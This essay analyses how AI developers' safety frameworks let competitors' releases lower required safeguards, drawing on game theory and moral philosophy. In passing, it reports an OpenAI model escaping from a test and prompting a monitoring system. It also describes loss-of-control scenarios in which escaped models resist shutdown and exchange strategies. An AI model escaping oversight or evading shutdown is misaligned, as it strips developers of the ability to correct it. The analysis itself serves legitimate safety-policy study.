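The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also explicitly approve the report. The Trust can request external reviews of Risk Reports as well.

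OpenAI's section 4.3 requires no such additional approval, but it does require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's rules on marginal risk analysis don't set that minimum. For known weapons, however, Anthropic must at least maintain its own existing level of protection, which could be much stricter than OpenAI's condition if the rival has almost no safeguards.

These requirements still depend on Anthropic's own judgement of whether industry-wide risk is high, whether the company relies partly on marginal risk, and whether that reliance is major. Risk Reports also follow their own schedule, so a comparison with rivals could become public after the release it helped justify. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not require that analysis to cover the four subjects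 above.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies' rules were less detailed in October 2025, when Williams and colleagues compared them. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention marginal risk relative to competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

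The September version also allows Google DeepMind to change its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. If the other model's weights are free to download, this is access-counting, because a thief who stole Google DeepMind's weights would gain little. It is less clear how the rule applies to a rival's hosted model. Customers can use such a model, but outsiders don't have its weights unless someone has stolen them. Weak security makes theft more likely, but treating it as if a theft had already happened would overstate what attackers have.

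Meta's rule affects whether a model reaches the critical threshold in the first place. Under its February 2025 framework, a model is "uniquely enabling" if it is an essential controlling factor in an outcome. It reaches the critical threshold only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without it. If Birch followed this rule and Alder had released an unguarded equivalent, attackers could succeed without Birch's model, so Birch's model would stay below the threshold. If Alder's safeguards stopped the attackers, Birch's unguarded model could be what made the attack possible, and it would then reach the threshold.

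Taken literally, Meta's rule is therefore access-counting. On this reading, once both unguarded models are available, neither is essential, because attackers could use the other. Even Alder's model would no longer meet the definition if Alder assessed it again. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

Meta also considers potential benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may make Meta more willing to deploy those models with fewer safeguards. Other companies could then cite Meta's models as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

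Microsoft considers how much a model helps people beyond currently available tools and information. This baseline changes as new tools and information become available, and it includes open-weight models because people can download and use them. Amazon assesses whether a model materially helps people beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think "existing tools" might include other companies' models. If the phrase covers only search engines and similar tools, a rival's AI release would hardly change Amazon's baseline.

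| Rule | What a rival's release can affect | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Required safeguards | Mostly access-counting, but a rival's unreleased model can count |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Required safeguards | Partly access-counting, but a capability that a rival is about to reach can count |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The case for going ahead | Partly access-counting, since the comparison covers safeguards as well as capabilities |
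| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels | Access-counting for downloadable models, unclear for hosted ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses the critical threshold | Access-counting if taken literally |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The assessed level of a capability | Access-counting for open-weight models, unclear for hosted ones |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses a threshold | Unclear |

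None of these rules clearly treats a rival's well-guarded model as though everyone could use it. If Birch knew that Alder's safeguards worked, it would find little support for an unguarded release in the OpenAI and Anthropic rules that mention safeguards. The vaguer phrases about available or existing tools leave more room for capability-counting.

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Anthropic changed its rules so that it no longer commits unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends for the industry, citing the possible conduct of less careful developers. It made the change before the situation it feared had arisen, so this is not an example of a developer lowering a particular model's safeguards after a rival's release.

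Each company would have to disclose some of the ways rivals' models affected a particular release. If OpenAI adjusted its safeguards under section 4.3, it would have to acknowledge this publicly. If Anthropic judged industry-wide risk to be high, it would have to explain in a Risk Report, under version 3.4 of its rules, how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment. Less formal uses of such comparisons are harder to detect. For example, OpenAI's advisory group could take rivals' models into account under section 4.2 without adjusting any requirement.

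A company may also want to avoid a public adjustment because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it could weaken public trust and increase the company's legal liability. A company that has recognised a risk and installed safeguards against it would find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

The commercial reason for wanting weaker safeguards is also inferred. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may fear a competitive disadvantage because safeguards cost money and take time, but none of the frameworks they reviewed states this explicitly. According to Constantin, OpenAI added a monitoring system after one of its own models escaped from a test, and the system increases the computing power required by roughly 20%. OpenAI has made it mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models.

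Cybersecurity offers a test of how developers explain later releases. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

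OpenAI's reasons, as CNA reports them, were defensive. It said the model would help security researchers find flaws, test how attackers might exploit them and fix them first, at a time when OpenAI was seeing more attempts to misuse AI. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. The model had also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers, along with proposed fixes.

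This argument, about benefits and who gets access, differs from the argument that another release adds little risk because a rival already has a similar model. OpenAI would also have had difficulty using Mythos Preview to justify weaker safeguards under section 4.3. OpenAI's framework treats limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so the company would first have had to show that Anthropic's restrictions were not comparable to its own.

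Both companies limited access, but the order of the releases does not show why OpenAI did so. It may have followed the example Anthropic set in April, or its own Critical rating may have led it to restrict the model anyway.

On the day it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also made the older GPT-5.6 Cyber available to every customer in Daybreak Red, its access tier for advanced, authorised security work. The company's reported statements do not say it did this because the older model seemed less risky beside the new one, though one might infer that. If so, OpenAI was using marginal reasoning with its own model as the baseline.

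## Whether a second release adds nothing, and whether that would excuse it

A developer that wants to follow a rival's poorly guarded release can argue that its own model would change very little. Written out in full, this permission argument has seven steps:

1. A rival's model already has the dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than the ones the second developer would otherwise use.
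3. People who want to misuse the capability know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it.
4. Two such models together give them no more help than one.
5. Harm does not grow with the number of people who use such models.
6. A second release with weak safeguards therefore adds almost nothing to the total risk.
7. It is permissible to do what adds almost nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on something like the sixth step when they justified their competitor clauses in 2025, but Williams and colleagues found that neither company explained how it would show that the step holds. In the earlier example, Birch's unguarded model adds only 0.2 percentage points after Alder's because the example assumes that the first five steps are close to true. The seventh step is a moral claim, and someone could reject it even if the developer had all the facts right.

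### Checking a rival's model

Williams and colleagues identify three factual questions the developer has to answer: whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rival has equivalent safeguards, and whether lowering the developer's own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged.

In the first task, a developer risks overestimating the rival's model. The rival's press releases and research papers may be incomplete, exaggerate the model's performance, or report tests that nobody can compare with the developer's own. In the second, the developer risks underestimating the rival's safeguards. Questioning the model shows how it answers but may not reveal every protection behind the answers, such as measures the rival took before release. Two companies can also get equal protection from different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence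 that a model is less protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

Both errors make it look safe to lower safeguards when it isn't. The opposite errors do less harm to everyone else, because a developer that underrates its rival's model will keep protections it could have dropped, which costs money and annoys some customers but adds no risk. Developers could get better evidence by collaborating on evaluations, as companies have occasionally done. But the rival would have to agree, and it might not want to help a competitor justify weaker safeguards.

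The third task also requires deciding how much extra risk is "meaningful", the word OpenAI uses, or "small", the word Anthropic used. The answer then depends on what kind of harm the developer is considering.

### Misuse

The permission argument is most plausible for misuse. A second model that can help people build a biological weapon does not double the number who want to build one, and each may need only one model. If they can already get that help from Alder, they have little reason to go to Birch.

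Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold, even if the two models are equally capable, for the second release to add nothing. They do not claim the list is complete.

| Condition | What has to be true | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Would-be misusers know about the rival's poorly guarded model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little trouble | Questionable |
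| No complementarities | Using both models gives them no additional benefit | Unlikely |

Misusers may not know what the rival's model can do, because the rival may not have publicised it, and so they may stay with a more famous product. In the toxin case from the first section, a second developer's block on toxin questions prevented only one success per 1,000 attempts, because everyone knew about the rival's model. Suppose instead that half of the would-be poisoners know about it and the other half would fall back on a search engine and textbooks. The block then reduces successes per 1,000 attempts from 30 to between 24 and 25, so it prevents five or six rather than one, even though the rival's model is just as dangerous.

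Switching costs have the same effect. Williams and colleagues think these costs are probably low in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively hard because the user may need computing power and the skill to set the model up. A novice, who needs the most help from a model, might give up where a skilled team would manage.

The condition about complementarities is the weakest of the three, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than any one of them can alone. A second model is therefore not necessarily redundant if it scores the same as the first on a capability test.

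### Accidents and loss of control

Someone seeking help with an attack can use a rival's model instead. A rival's model is much less of a substitute when the harm comes from a model's unintended behavior, because the people at risk are those who happen to use that model.

Suppose Alder's chatbot has 50 million users and gives dangerous health advice to one in 100,000 of them each year, or 500 people. If Birch, which has 50 million users of its own, drops its safeguards and reaches the same error rate, the total rises to 1,000. Alder's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm to Birch's users, most of whom may never have used Alder's product. The total would stay at 500 only if all of Birch's users had switched from Alder's. Williams and colleagues make the same point about models that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts. They think that structural risks, which arise from how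 AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each additional deployment.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and say a second model like it could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the combined probability is 1.99% rather than 2%, because there is a 0.01% chance that both models would cause one. The second model therefore adds nearly as much risk as the first. Several escaped models could also amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and produce systems that are even harder to control.

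Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nevertheless applies to every area the framework tracks, including AI that speeds up AI research, where loss of control is at least as natural a worry as misuse. A developer using that rule would need a separate argument for each kind of harm a capability could cause. Evidence that terrorists can get equivalent help elsewhere would not be enough to justify weaker protection against a model's own misbehaviour.

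### Where a second release does add little

The factual claim that a second release adds nothing is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, equally capable and already widely used. Misusers are likely to know about it, and if other companies host it cheaply, misusers don't need their own hardware. The original developer cannot withdraw it or repair its safeguards, so the comparison will still be accurate next year. Anyone can also test the model, which leaves much less guesswork about its capabilities and safeguards.

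In those circumstances, refusing to answer a question that the open model answers equally well will prevent little misuse, so the earlier argument from the Wikipedia example seems right.

The argument that a second release adds nothing holds only if the two models are equally capable at the dangerous task, which a general ranking of their abilities does not establish. The argument also applies more to refusals than to other safeguards. If a would-be attacker starts with a hosted model, the company may notice and close the account or alert the authorities, but nobody has that opportunity when the attacker runs an open model at home. A developer could therefore have reason to relax its refusals but keep its monitoring.

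### Virus laboratories and the third developer

The online post that compared AI developers with a careless virus laboratory also addresses the moral question. Its author imagines the laboratory learning of another with equally poor security, and says this obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. The author accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that it can be when everybody's life is at risk. The author also considers such reasoning uncooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

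The comparison is persuasive partly because the second laboratory adds a lot of risk. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a year rises from about 11% to about 21%. This makes the example resemble accidents and loss of control, where the permission argument already fails on the facts. Misuse is more like a laboratory mailing virus samples to anyone who asks when another laboratory already does. Most people would still condemn the second laboratory, but they could not cite extra pandemics as the reason.

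A reader replied to the post's separate suggestion of dividing the total risk equally among developers. The reader imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone and a 10% chance of making that system safe. The first to build such a system decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The reader gave the results for two and three developers, and the first row is calculated the same way.

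| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of disaster | Percentage points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The chance of disaster is 90% of the chance that anyone succeeds. A third developer makes a difference only if the other two both fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). It must then succeed, and its system must be unsafe, so it adds 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 2.88 percentage points, to the chance of disaster. A one-third share of the total risk would be almost 30 points.

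The result depends heavily on the reader's assumptions, under which the third developer adds little because the other two are almost certain to produce the system without it. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, or about a third of the total. The post's author agreed that the equal division was too simple, but replied that it is more accurate when the risk is smaller.

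The risk a second release adds also depends on whether the systems would fail independently. The developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, where a shared flaw would make any one system fatal, a second system adds no further risk.

The calculation also holds the other developers' behaviour constant. The reader acknowledged that it leaves out possible coordination and the greater chance that someone will defect when more parties are involved. Suppose the third developer's arrival makes everyone hurry, cutting each one's chance of making the system safe from 10% to 5%. The chance of disaster then rises to 94.24%, so the third developer adds 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88. An unusually careful newcomer could have the opposite effect. If it had a 50% chance of making its system safe and the others stayed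 at 10%, the chance of disaster would fall from 86.4% to about 76%.

Another reader raised a similar objection, that people who work on advanced AI justify it by saying they are improving the odds, not that they add little risk. This defence differs from the permission argument, and it requires evidence that the developer is safer than its rivals. The post's author replied that the post criticised the use of marginal risk as an institutional concept, not individuals' reasons for their work.

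Even on the reader's own figures, the second release adds 2.88 percentage points of risk, or about a one-in-35 chance of killing everyone. That is small only compared with the 86.4% risk already there.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer might say that its own contribution does not matter because it makes only a small difference, or because it makes none at all. Philosophers have generally found the first claim easier to answer.

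Derek Parfit (1984) lists ignoring small chances among five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. A nuclear engineer should take into account a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though it may be irrational to worry about the same chance of killing one person. Anyone who runs a small risk very many times should also take it into account. Birch's 0.2 points amount to a one-in-500 chance of catastrophe each year. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is an average of 2,000 deaths a year, which Birch would have to weigh against the benefits of its release. Birch cannot tell whether those benefits are large enough by comparing 0.2 points with the existing 3%.

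Small harms can also be certain but hard to notice. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in English in 1975, describes 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so the villagers lose their lunch again, but nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, and every bandit goes home convinced that he has harmed no one. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, someone who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for that hundredth. This applies readily to accidents, where each additional user of a faulty model adds to the total harm.

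It doesn't apply when an outcome has a sharp boundary. Glover's example is an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. A misuser who already has all the help he needs may be a similar case. If so, the developer can make the stronger claim that its release has no effect.

Glover examines that claim through the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that the same defence would excuse working as a contract killer or supervising a gas chamber, since someone can always be found to do those jobs. Yet a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, will find the defence hard to refute.

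Glover thinks it helps little to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how the act is described. "What if every scientist worked on these weapons?" sounds alarming. But the scientist proposes to take the job only where an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the results would be no worse if everyone followed that policy. A developer could likewise describe its policy as lowering safeguards only where a rival has already made them useless.

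Glover also considers a principle from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. A developer could refuse to release a dangerous model on these grounds, even if refusing saved nobody. Glover doubts this principle too, because he suspects that people who refuse when it makes the outcome worse are protecting their own moral purity while others are harmed. That criticism is weaker against a developer whose refusal only costs it revenue.

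His own answer is that the scientist has usually left something out. Glover mentions several side effects of taking the job, and three of them have counterparts in AI development:

- The scientist could have done something more useful. A developer likewise has other models it could release, or could spend the time improving its safeguards.
- By taking the job he makes the work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas a refusal on principle slightly discredits it. A developer known for caution has more influence of this kind than an obscure one.
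- He can campaign against weapons research while doing it, but people will think him a hypocrite and the campaign will suffer. Anthropic's old competitor clause combined lower safeguards with a promise to press the US government for regulation, and would have faced the same difficulty.

Side effects can also compound, as in a run on a currency, where each sale lowers confidence and prompts more sales. A developer that lowers its safeguards gives the next one another weakly protected model to cite. Still, Glover does not claim that side effects are always decisive. He imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects, and says side effects might favour that scientist taking the job. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, says that on the view Glover defends, an act that genuinely makes no difference isn't wrong.

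On fairness, Glover distinguishes a person who stops pushing a car, which makes the others push harder, from one who stays home on election day, which burdens nobody. The Pomona College notes also object that unfairness might be bad even when it burdens nobody. A developer that drops its safeguards seems closer to the person who stops pushing, because it saves money and time while its competitors bear the cost of their own safeguards and have to sell against a cheaper or less restrictive product.

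### What developers do together

Parfit uses an example about trapped miners to reject counting by equal shares, the method that the online post proposed and that might seem a better answer to the developer who claims to make no difference. Four people can raise a lift and save 100 lives, and four volunteers are already available. A fifth could join them or save ten other people alone. If he joins, his share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so by this method he should join. Ten people then die needlessly, because the four could have saved the 100 without him. He should instead compare what will happen if he joins with what will happen if he doesn't, which is the difference marginal risk is meant to measure.

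But Parfit thinks it is also a mistake to ask only that question. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The death is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. Given what the other did, neither shooter made the man's fate worse, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit's 1984 solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

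Parfit decides who belongs to the set by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He compares two cases in which X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. In the first, Y murders the man before the poison works, and X and Y have harmed him together. In the second, Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Y would not have done this if X had not already poisoned the man, so the smallest group is X alone, and Y acts rightly.

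For AI, the distinction depends on what the second developer would have done otherwise. If Birch would have released an unguarded model whatever Alder did, both belong to the group that causes the harm. If Birch dropped its safeguards only because Alder had made them pointless, it looks more like the Y who saves a life. A competitor clause is supposed to describe this second situation. But to use the excuse, Birch would need a benefit to weigh against the remaining risk, as Y has, and outsiders would have to take its word about what it would have done.

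Parfit later withdrew the claim that we need to appeal to the effects of what people do together, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (1988). There he holds that the two shooters acted wrongly as a pair, but that neither man acted wrongly individually in what he calls the objective sense, which concerns what a person ought to do if he knew all the relevant facts. Blame depends on a subjective sense, which concerns what the person had reason to believe. If each man intended to kill and did not know about the other, both acted wrongly in that sense, and Parfit would punish each as severely as a successful murderer.

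He illustrates the difference with another group of ten miners, trapped by rising water in either shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. If the shafts are equally likely, one should close the third gate, because closing either of the others would save only five on average. This is so even though the third gate is certain not to be the best choice in hindsight.

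Birch faces this kind of uncertainty about Alder's safeguards. Birch's unguarded model would add 0.2 points if the safeguards are useless and 1.7 if they work. If Birch is 80% sure that they are useless, the expected increase is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.7, or 0.5 points, which is the most its rule allows. If it is any less sure, the release would exceed that limit. A developer can therefore think the permission argument is probably sound in its case and still have good reason not to act on it.

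Birch might know that Alder's model is unguarded. The total risk depends on both companies' choices. The following table uses the earlier figures and an assumed risk of 1.4% if both install safeguards.

| | Birch has safeguards | Birch has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder has safeguards** | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| **Alder has none** | 3.0% | 3.2% |

If neither has safeguards, Birch can reduce the risk by only 0.2 points on its own, and so can Alder. Together they could reduce it by 1.8. Parfit argues that when acting alone does no harm, and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, each person should aim for the better outcome. If Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder will install safeguards, the expected reduction from Birch's safeguards rises from 0.2 to 0.34 points (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.6).

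Safeguards do impose a burden, however, and Parfit recognises that even a small burden changes the problem. If the burden on Birch outweighs the value of the 0.2 points, things get slightly worse when Birch alone installs safeguards, so Birch has to predict what Alder will do. An agreement is possible when Alder's model is a hosted service, but once Alder has published the weights, it can no longer move to the top row, and Birch has a much better case for relaxing its refusals.

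Parfit's draft is also relevant to developers that agree to relax their safeguards rather than keep them. If the two shooters agreed beforehand that both would fire, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot. Something similar can happen without collusion. Each developer may publish a rule under which it will relax its safeguards if the other does, and each rule then gives the other less reason to keep its own safeguards in place.

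In the general problem Kagan (2011) describes, a large enough group produces a bad result, although no individual's act seems to make a difference. Some consequentialists accept that if each person knows he cannot improve the outcome, each may be acting rightly even though together they produce a bad one. Someone who believes in rights can answer that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have been hurt just as badly anyway. This answer applies less directly to an AI developer, whose model harms people through a misuser's choices, but it does not depend on calculating how much harm each party added.

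### Several sufficient causes in law

Courts often decide whether someone caused an injury by asking whether it would have happened without that person's conduct. This test gives a strange result when several people each did enough to cause the injury, because each can truthfully say it would have happened anyway. Parfit quotes the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who think the test fails in such cases unless one also asks whether an act would generally have been enough to cause the injury. They would treat an act as murder if it was intended to shorten a life, would normally have done so, and failed only because something else killed the victim first.

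Williams and colleagues offer an analogy from civil liability. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that its failure made no difference, because if it alone had protected him, he would still have been exposed at the other four mines. Four of the five would have had to protect him to prevent the disease. Some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every company liable, under doctrines that abandon the but-for test when several parties contributed to a harm.

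The brief suggests that AI developers could face the same treatment where several models contribute to the harm of one person, as might happen with fake sexual images. It does not offer a full legal analysis or discuss any court decision about AI. The analogy is also limited because all five mines exposed the worker, whereas an attacker might use only Alder's model. In that case, Birch's unguarded model contributed nothing to the attack, however reckless its release was. If the attacker used Birch's model, Birch would be like a mine owner arguing that the other mines had exposed the worker too.

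## Whether a rolling baseline rewards speed

Companies respond to what a rule makes profitable as well as to what it lets them excuse. The first-mover burden should make developers want to release second, but critics say a rolling baseline rewards speed. A small invented game helps show when each is true.

### The payoffs of going first, going second and skipping safeguards

Alder and Birch have built the same model, and either could release it first. The first release earns 10 and the second earns 6, because some early customers stay with the product they know. Adequate safeguards cost 3.

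Under a fixed baseline, both developers have to install safeguards, so the first earns 7 and the second earns 3. Going first earns 4 more than going second, which is the difference between their market rewards (10 − 6).

Suppose instead that the first developer installs safeguards and the second uses a capability-counting baseline. The second developer treats the dangerous capability as already present and skips safeguards, so the first earns 7 and the second earns 6. The advantage of going first is now only 1. If safeguards cost more than 4, each developer would rather go second. At a cost of 5, for example, the first would earn 5 and the second would still earn 6.

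Under an access-counting baseline, the second developer cannot use a well-guarded rival as an excuse. It has to install safeguards too, and the payoffs return to 7 and 3. (In the earlier three-developer example Birch had slightly less risk to remove than Alder, so its safeguards might cost a little under 3.)

The first developer might also skip safeguards and go unpunished, in which case it earns 10. Either rolling baseline then lets the second developer skip them too, so the second developer earns 6 and neither has safeguards. Under a fixed baseline, the second developer would still have to pay for safeguards and earn 3.

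| Baseline | First developer's choice | First earns | Second earns | First developer's lead | Who has safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Installs safeguards | 7 | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Capability-counting | Installs safeguards | 7 | 6 | 1 | First only |
| Access-counting | Installs safeguards | 7 | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Fixed | Skips them | 10 | 3 | 7 | Second only |
| Either rolling baseline | Skips them | 10 | 6 | 4 | Neither |

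If the first developer acts the same way under each baseline, neither rolling baseline gives it a larger lead than the fixed baseline does. Relief goes only to the second developer, so it can only narrow the gap. The reward for speed comes from the market. When the first developer complies, a fixed or access-counting baseline leaves that reward unchanged, while a capability-counting baseline shifts most of it to the second developer.

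Skipping safeguards raises the first developer's earnings by 3 under every baseline, so an expected penalty above 3 would make skipping them unprofitable under any of them. Saying that a rolling baseline rewards speed therefore seems to confuse the advantage of being early with the advantage of skipping safeguards.

The choice of baseline matters more if a developer cares about its lead over its rival, perhaps because investors and staff prefer the front-runner. Skipping safeguards then widens the lead from 4 to 7 under a fixed baseline and from 1 to 4 under a capability-counting baseline. Under an access-counting baseline, a rival that can promptly skip safeguards too also saves 3, so the lead stays at 4 and a developer that only wants to stay ahead gains nothing.

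One kind of rolling baseline does reward going first. Anthropic's competitor clause in versions 2.0 to 2.2 could apply when a rival was merely about to reach a capability. Under such a clause, the first developer could avoid the first-mover burden by pointing to the rival's coming release and skipping its own safeguards. Its payoff would rise from 7 to 10 while the rival's stayed at 6, so its lead would grow from 1 to 4.

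A capability-counting baseline can also reward speed among followers. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer excused from building them could release as soon as its rival did, if its model was ready. It would therefore have reason to finish a model without safeguards and hold it until the rival released.

### Whether the least careful developer sets the standard

Williams and colleagues fear that the least responsible developer could set the industry's baseline, but that developer does not have to be fast. Suppose Alder and Birch release guarded models, and Cedar arrives third with an equally capable model and no safeguards. If misusers can easily switch to Cedar's model, Cedar has changed the baseline despite releasing last, and Alder and Birch can both argue that their safeguards now achieve little. Alder's earlier release did not have this effect, because its guarded model gave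 other developers no such argument under a rule that counts what misusers can already access.

Part of the claim is true even without a marginal-risk rule. A misuser who knows about all three models will choose the least protected one, so Cedar's safeguards largely determine what help is available. The rule's added effect is to let Alder and Birch weaken their safeguards, which matters most for accidents and for misusers who would not have switched to Cedar.

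The least careful developer sets the standard only among developers with comparable capabilities, and only for people who can use its model. A careless developer with a much weaker model does not set the standard for the most capable developers, because its model cannot replace theirs in the dangerous task.

OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety." If every developer kept this promise and judged its rivals correctly, none could start such a race, because each may relax only after another has fallen short. But a single developer that hadn't made the promise could still start one, and the others could then relax almost to its level.

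Someone could defend such clauses as a deterrent. Cedar saves 3 by skipping safeguards, but if Alder and Birch respond by skipping theirs, they save 3 each and Cedar gains no ground on them. Cedar might then decide that defection isn't worth it. This defence is stronger if Cedar cares mainly about its lead, expects the others to respond and cannot profit much before they do. If Cedar simply wants the extra 3, the threat won't deter it, and carrying out the threat leaves the public with three unguarded models instead of one.

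### Preemption and waiting

Economists use two standard kinds of game to study decisions about when to act. In a preemption game, each player would prefer to act later but acts early because they fear the other will act first. In a waiting game, each player wants somebody to act but would rather the other did it.

Suppose Alder and Birch both plan to release in December, when their models will be well tested. Alder can be first by releasing in November, so Birch considers October, and Alder considers September. They stop only when the model would be so unfinished that releasing it first is worth no more than releasing a better one second. Each may earn less than if both had kept to December.

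The capability-counting game becomes a waiting game once safeguards cost more than 4. Take a cost of 5, and suppose that if both release at once, each earns 8 before paying for safeguards, since neither can cite the other's earlier release. A developer that releases alone earns 5, one that follows earns 6, and both earn nothing if neither releases. If Birch releases with probability *p*, Alder's two choices have these expected payoffs:

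Release: 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

Wait: 6*p*

They are equal when *p* is five-eighths. If both developers release with that probability, there is a 14% chance that neither does. The delay might be good for safety, but once one developer releases a guarded model, the other can follow without safeguards.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models AI releases as a preemption game. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. Two firms start developing at the same time, and each chooses when to release. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and better models do less harm. Both firms prefer to earn money sooner, and the one that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

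In one of Qi's numerical examples, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. If we take the paper's unit of time to be a year, a firm without rivals would release after about 29 months, when its model had reached 91% of its maximum quality. With one rival, the first release comes after less than five months, at 32% of maximum quality. Counting the harm, it would be best for society if the release came after about 32 months.

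Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date, but the example's payoffs don't support this. If the firms release together, they split the market and each earns about 0.15. A firm that lets its rival go first and releases at 29 months earns about 0.21, even with only 30% of the market. The leader also earns 0.21, so the more plausible result is one early release and one much later. An earlier step in the paper also rules out both firms releasing together before the date a firm without rivals would choose.

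The model has no rolling baseline, and neither firm has to install safeguards. But Qi's condition for the first release, that leading must be worth as much as following, makes it fairly easy to work out what a baseline would do. Suppose safeguards take 30% of a firm's revenue:

| Who pays for safeguards | When the first release comes |
|---|---|
| Both firms | 4.6 months |
| Only the first firm | 7.5 months |
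| Only the second firm | 3 months |
| Neither firm | 4.6 months |

When both firms add safeguards, the burden reduces the value of leading and following in the same proportion, so the release date does not change. When only the first firm adds them, following becomes more attractive and the race slows down. In this capability-counting case, the first model would be released at 47% of maximum quality instead of 32%, but the second would have no safeguards. The race is fastest when the first firm ignores a fixed requirement that the second obeys, which matches the lead of 7 in the simpler game.

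Qi also argues that more competitors lead to earlier releases, because the followers have to share what the leader leaves. With a third firm, the first release in the same example comes after about two months. The calculation keeps the leader's share at 70% regardless of how many firms compete, which may exaggerate the effect.

A minimum quality standard can stop this race, because no firm can gain by releasing before it meets the standard. A tax on expected harm helps less. In Qi's example it delays release from less than five months to about nine, which closes 54% of the gap in social welfare. A compulsory waiting period makes matters worse if developers have to freeze their models on entering review, because they submit earlier versions to get a place in the queue. That result would reverse if they could keep improving the models while they waited.

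### Safety as the price of speed

The first formal model of AI races, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety rather than release dates. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

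Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

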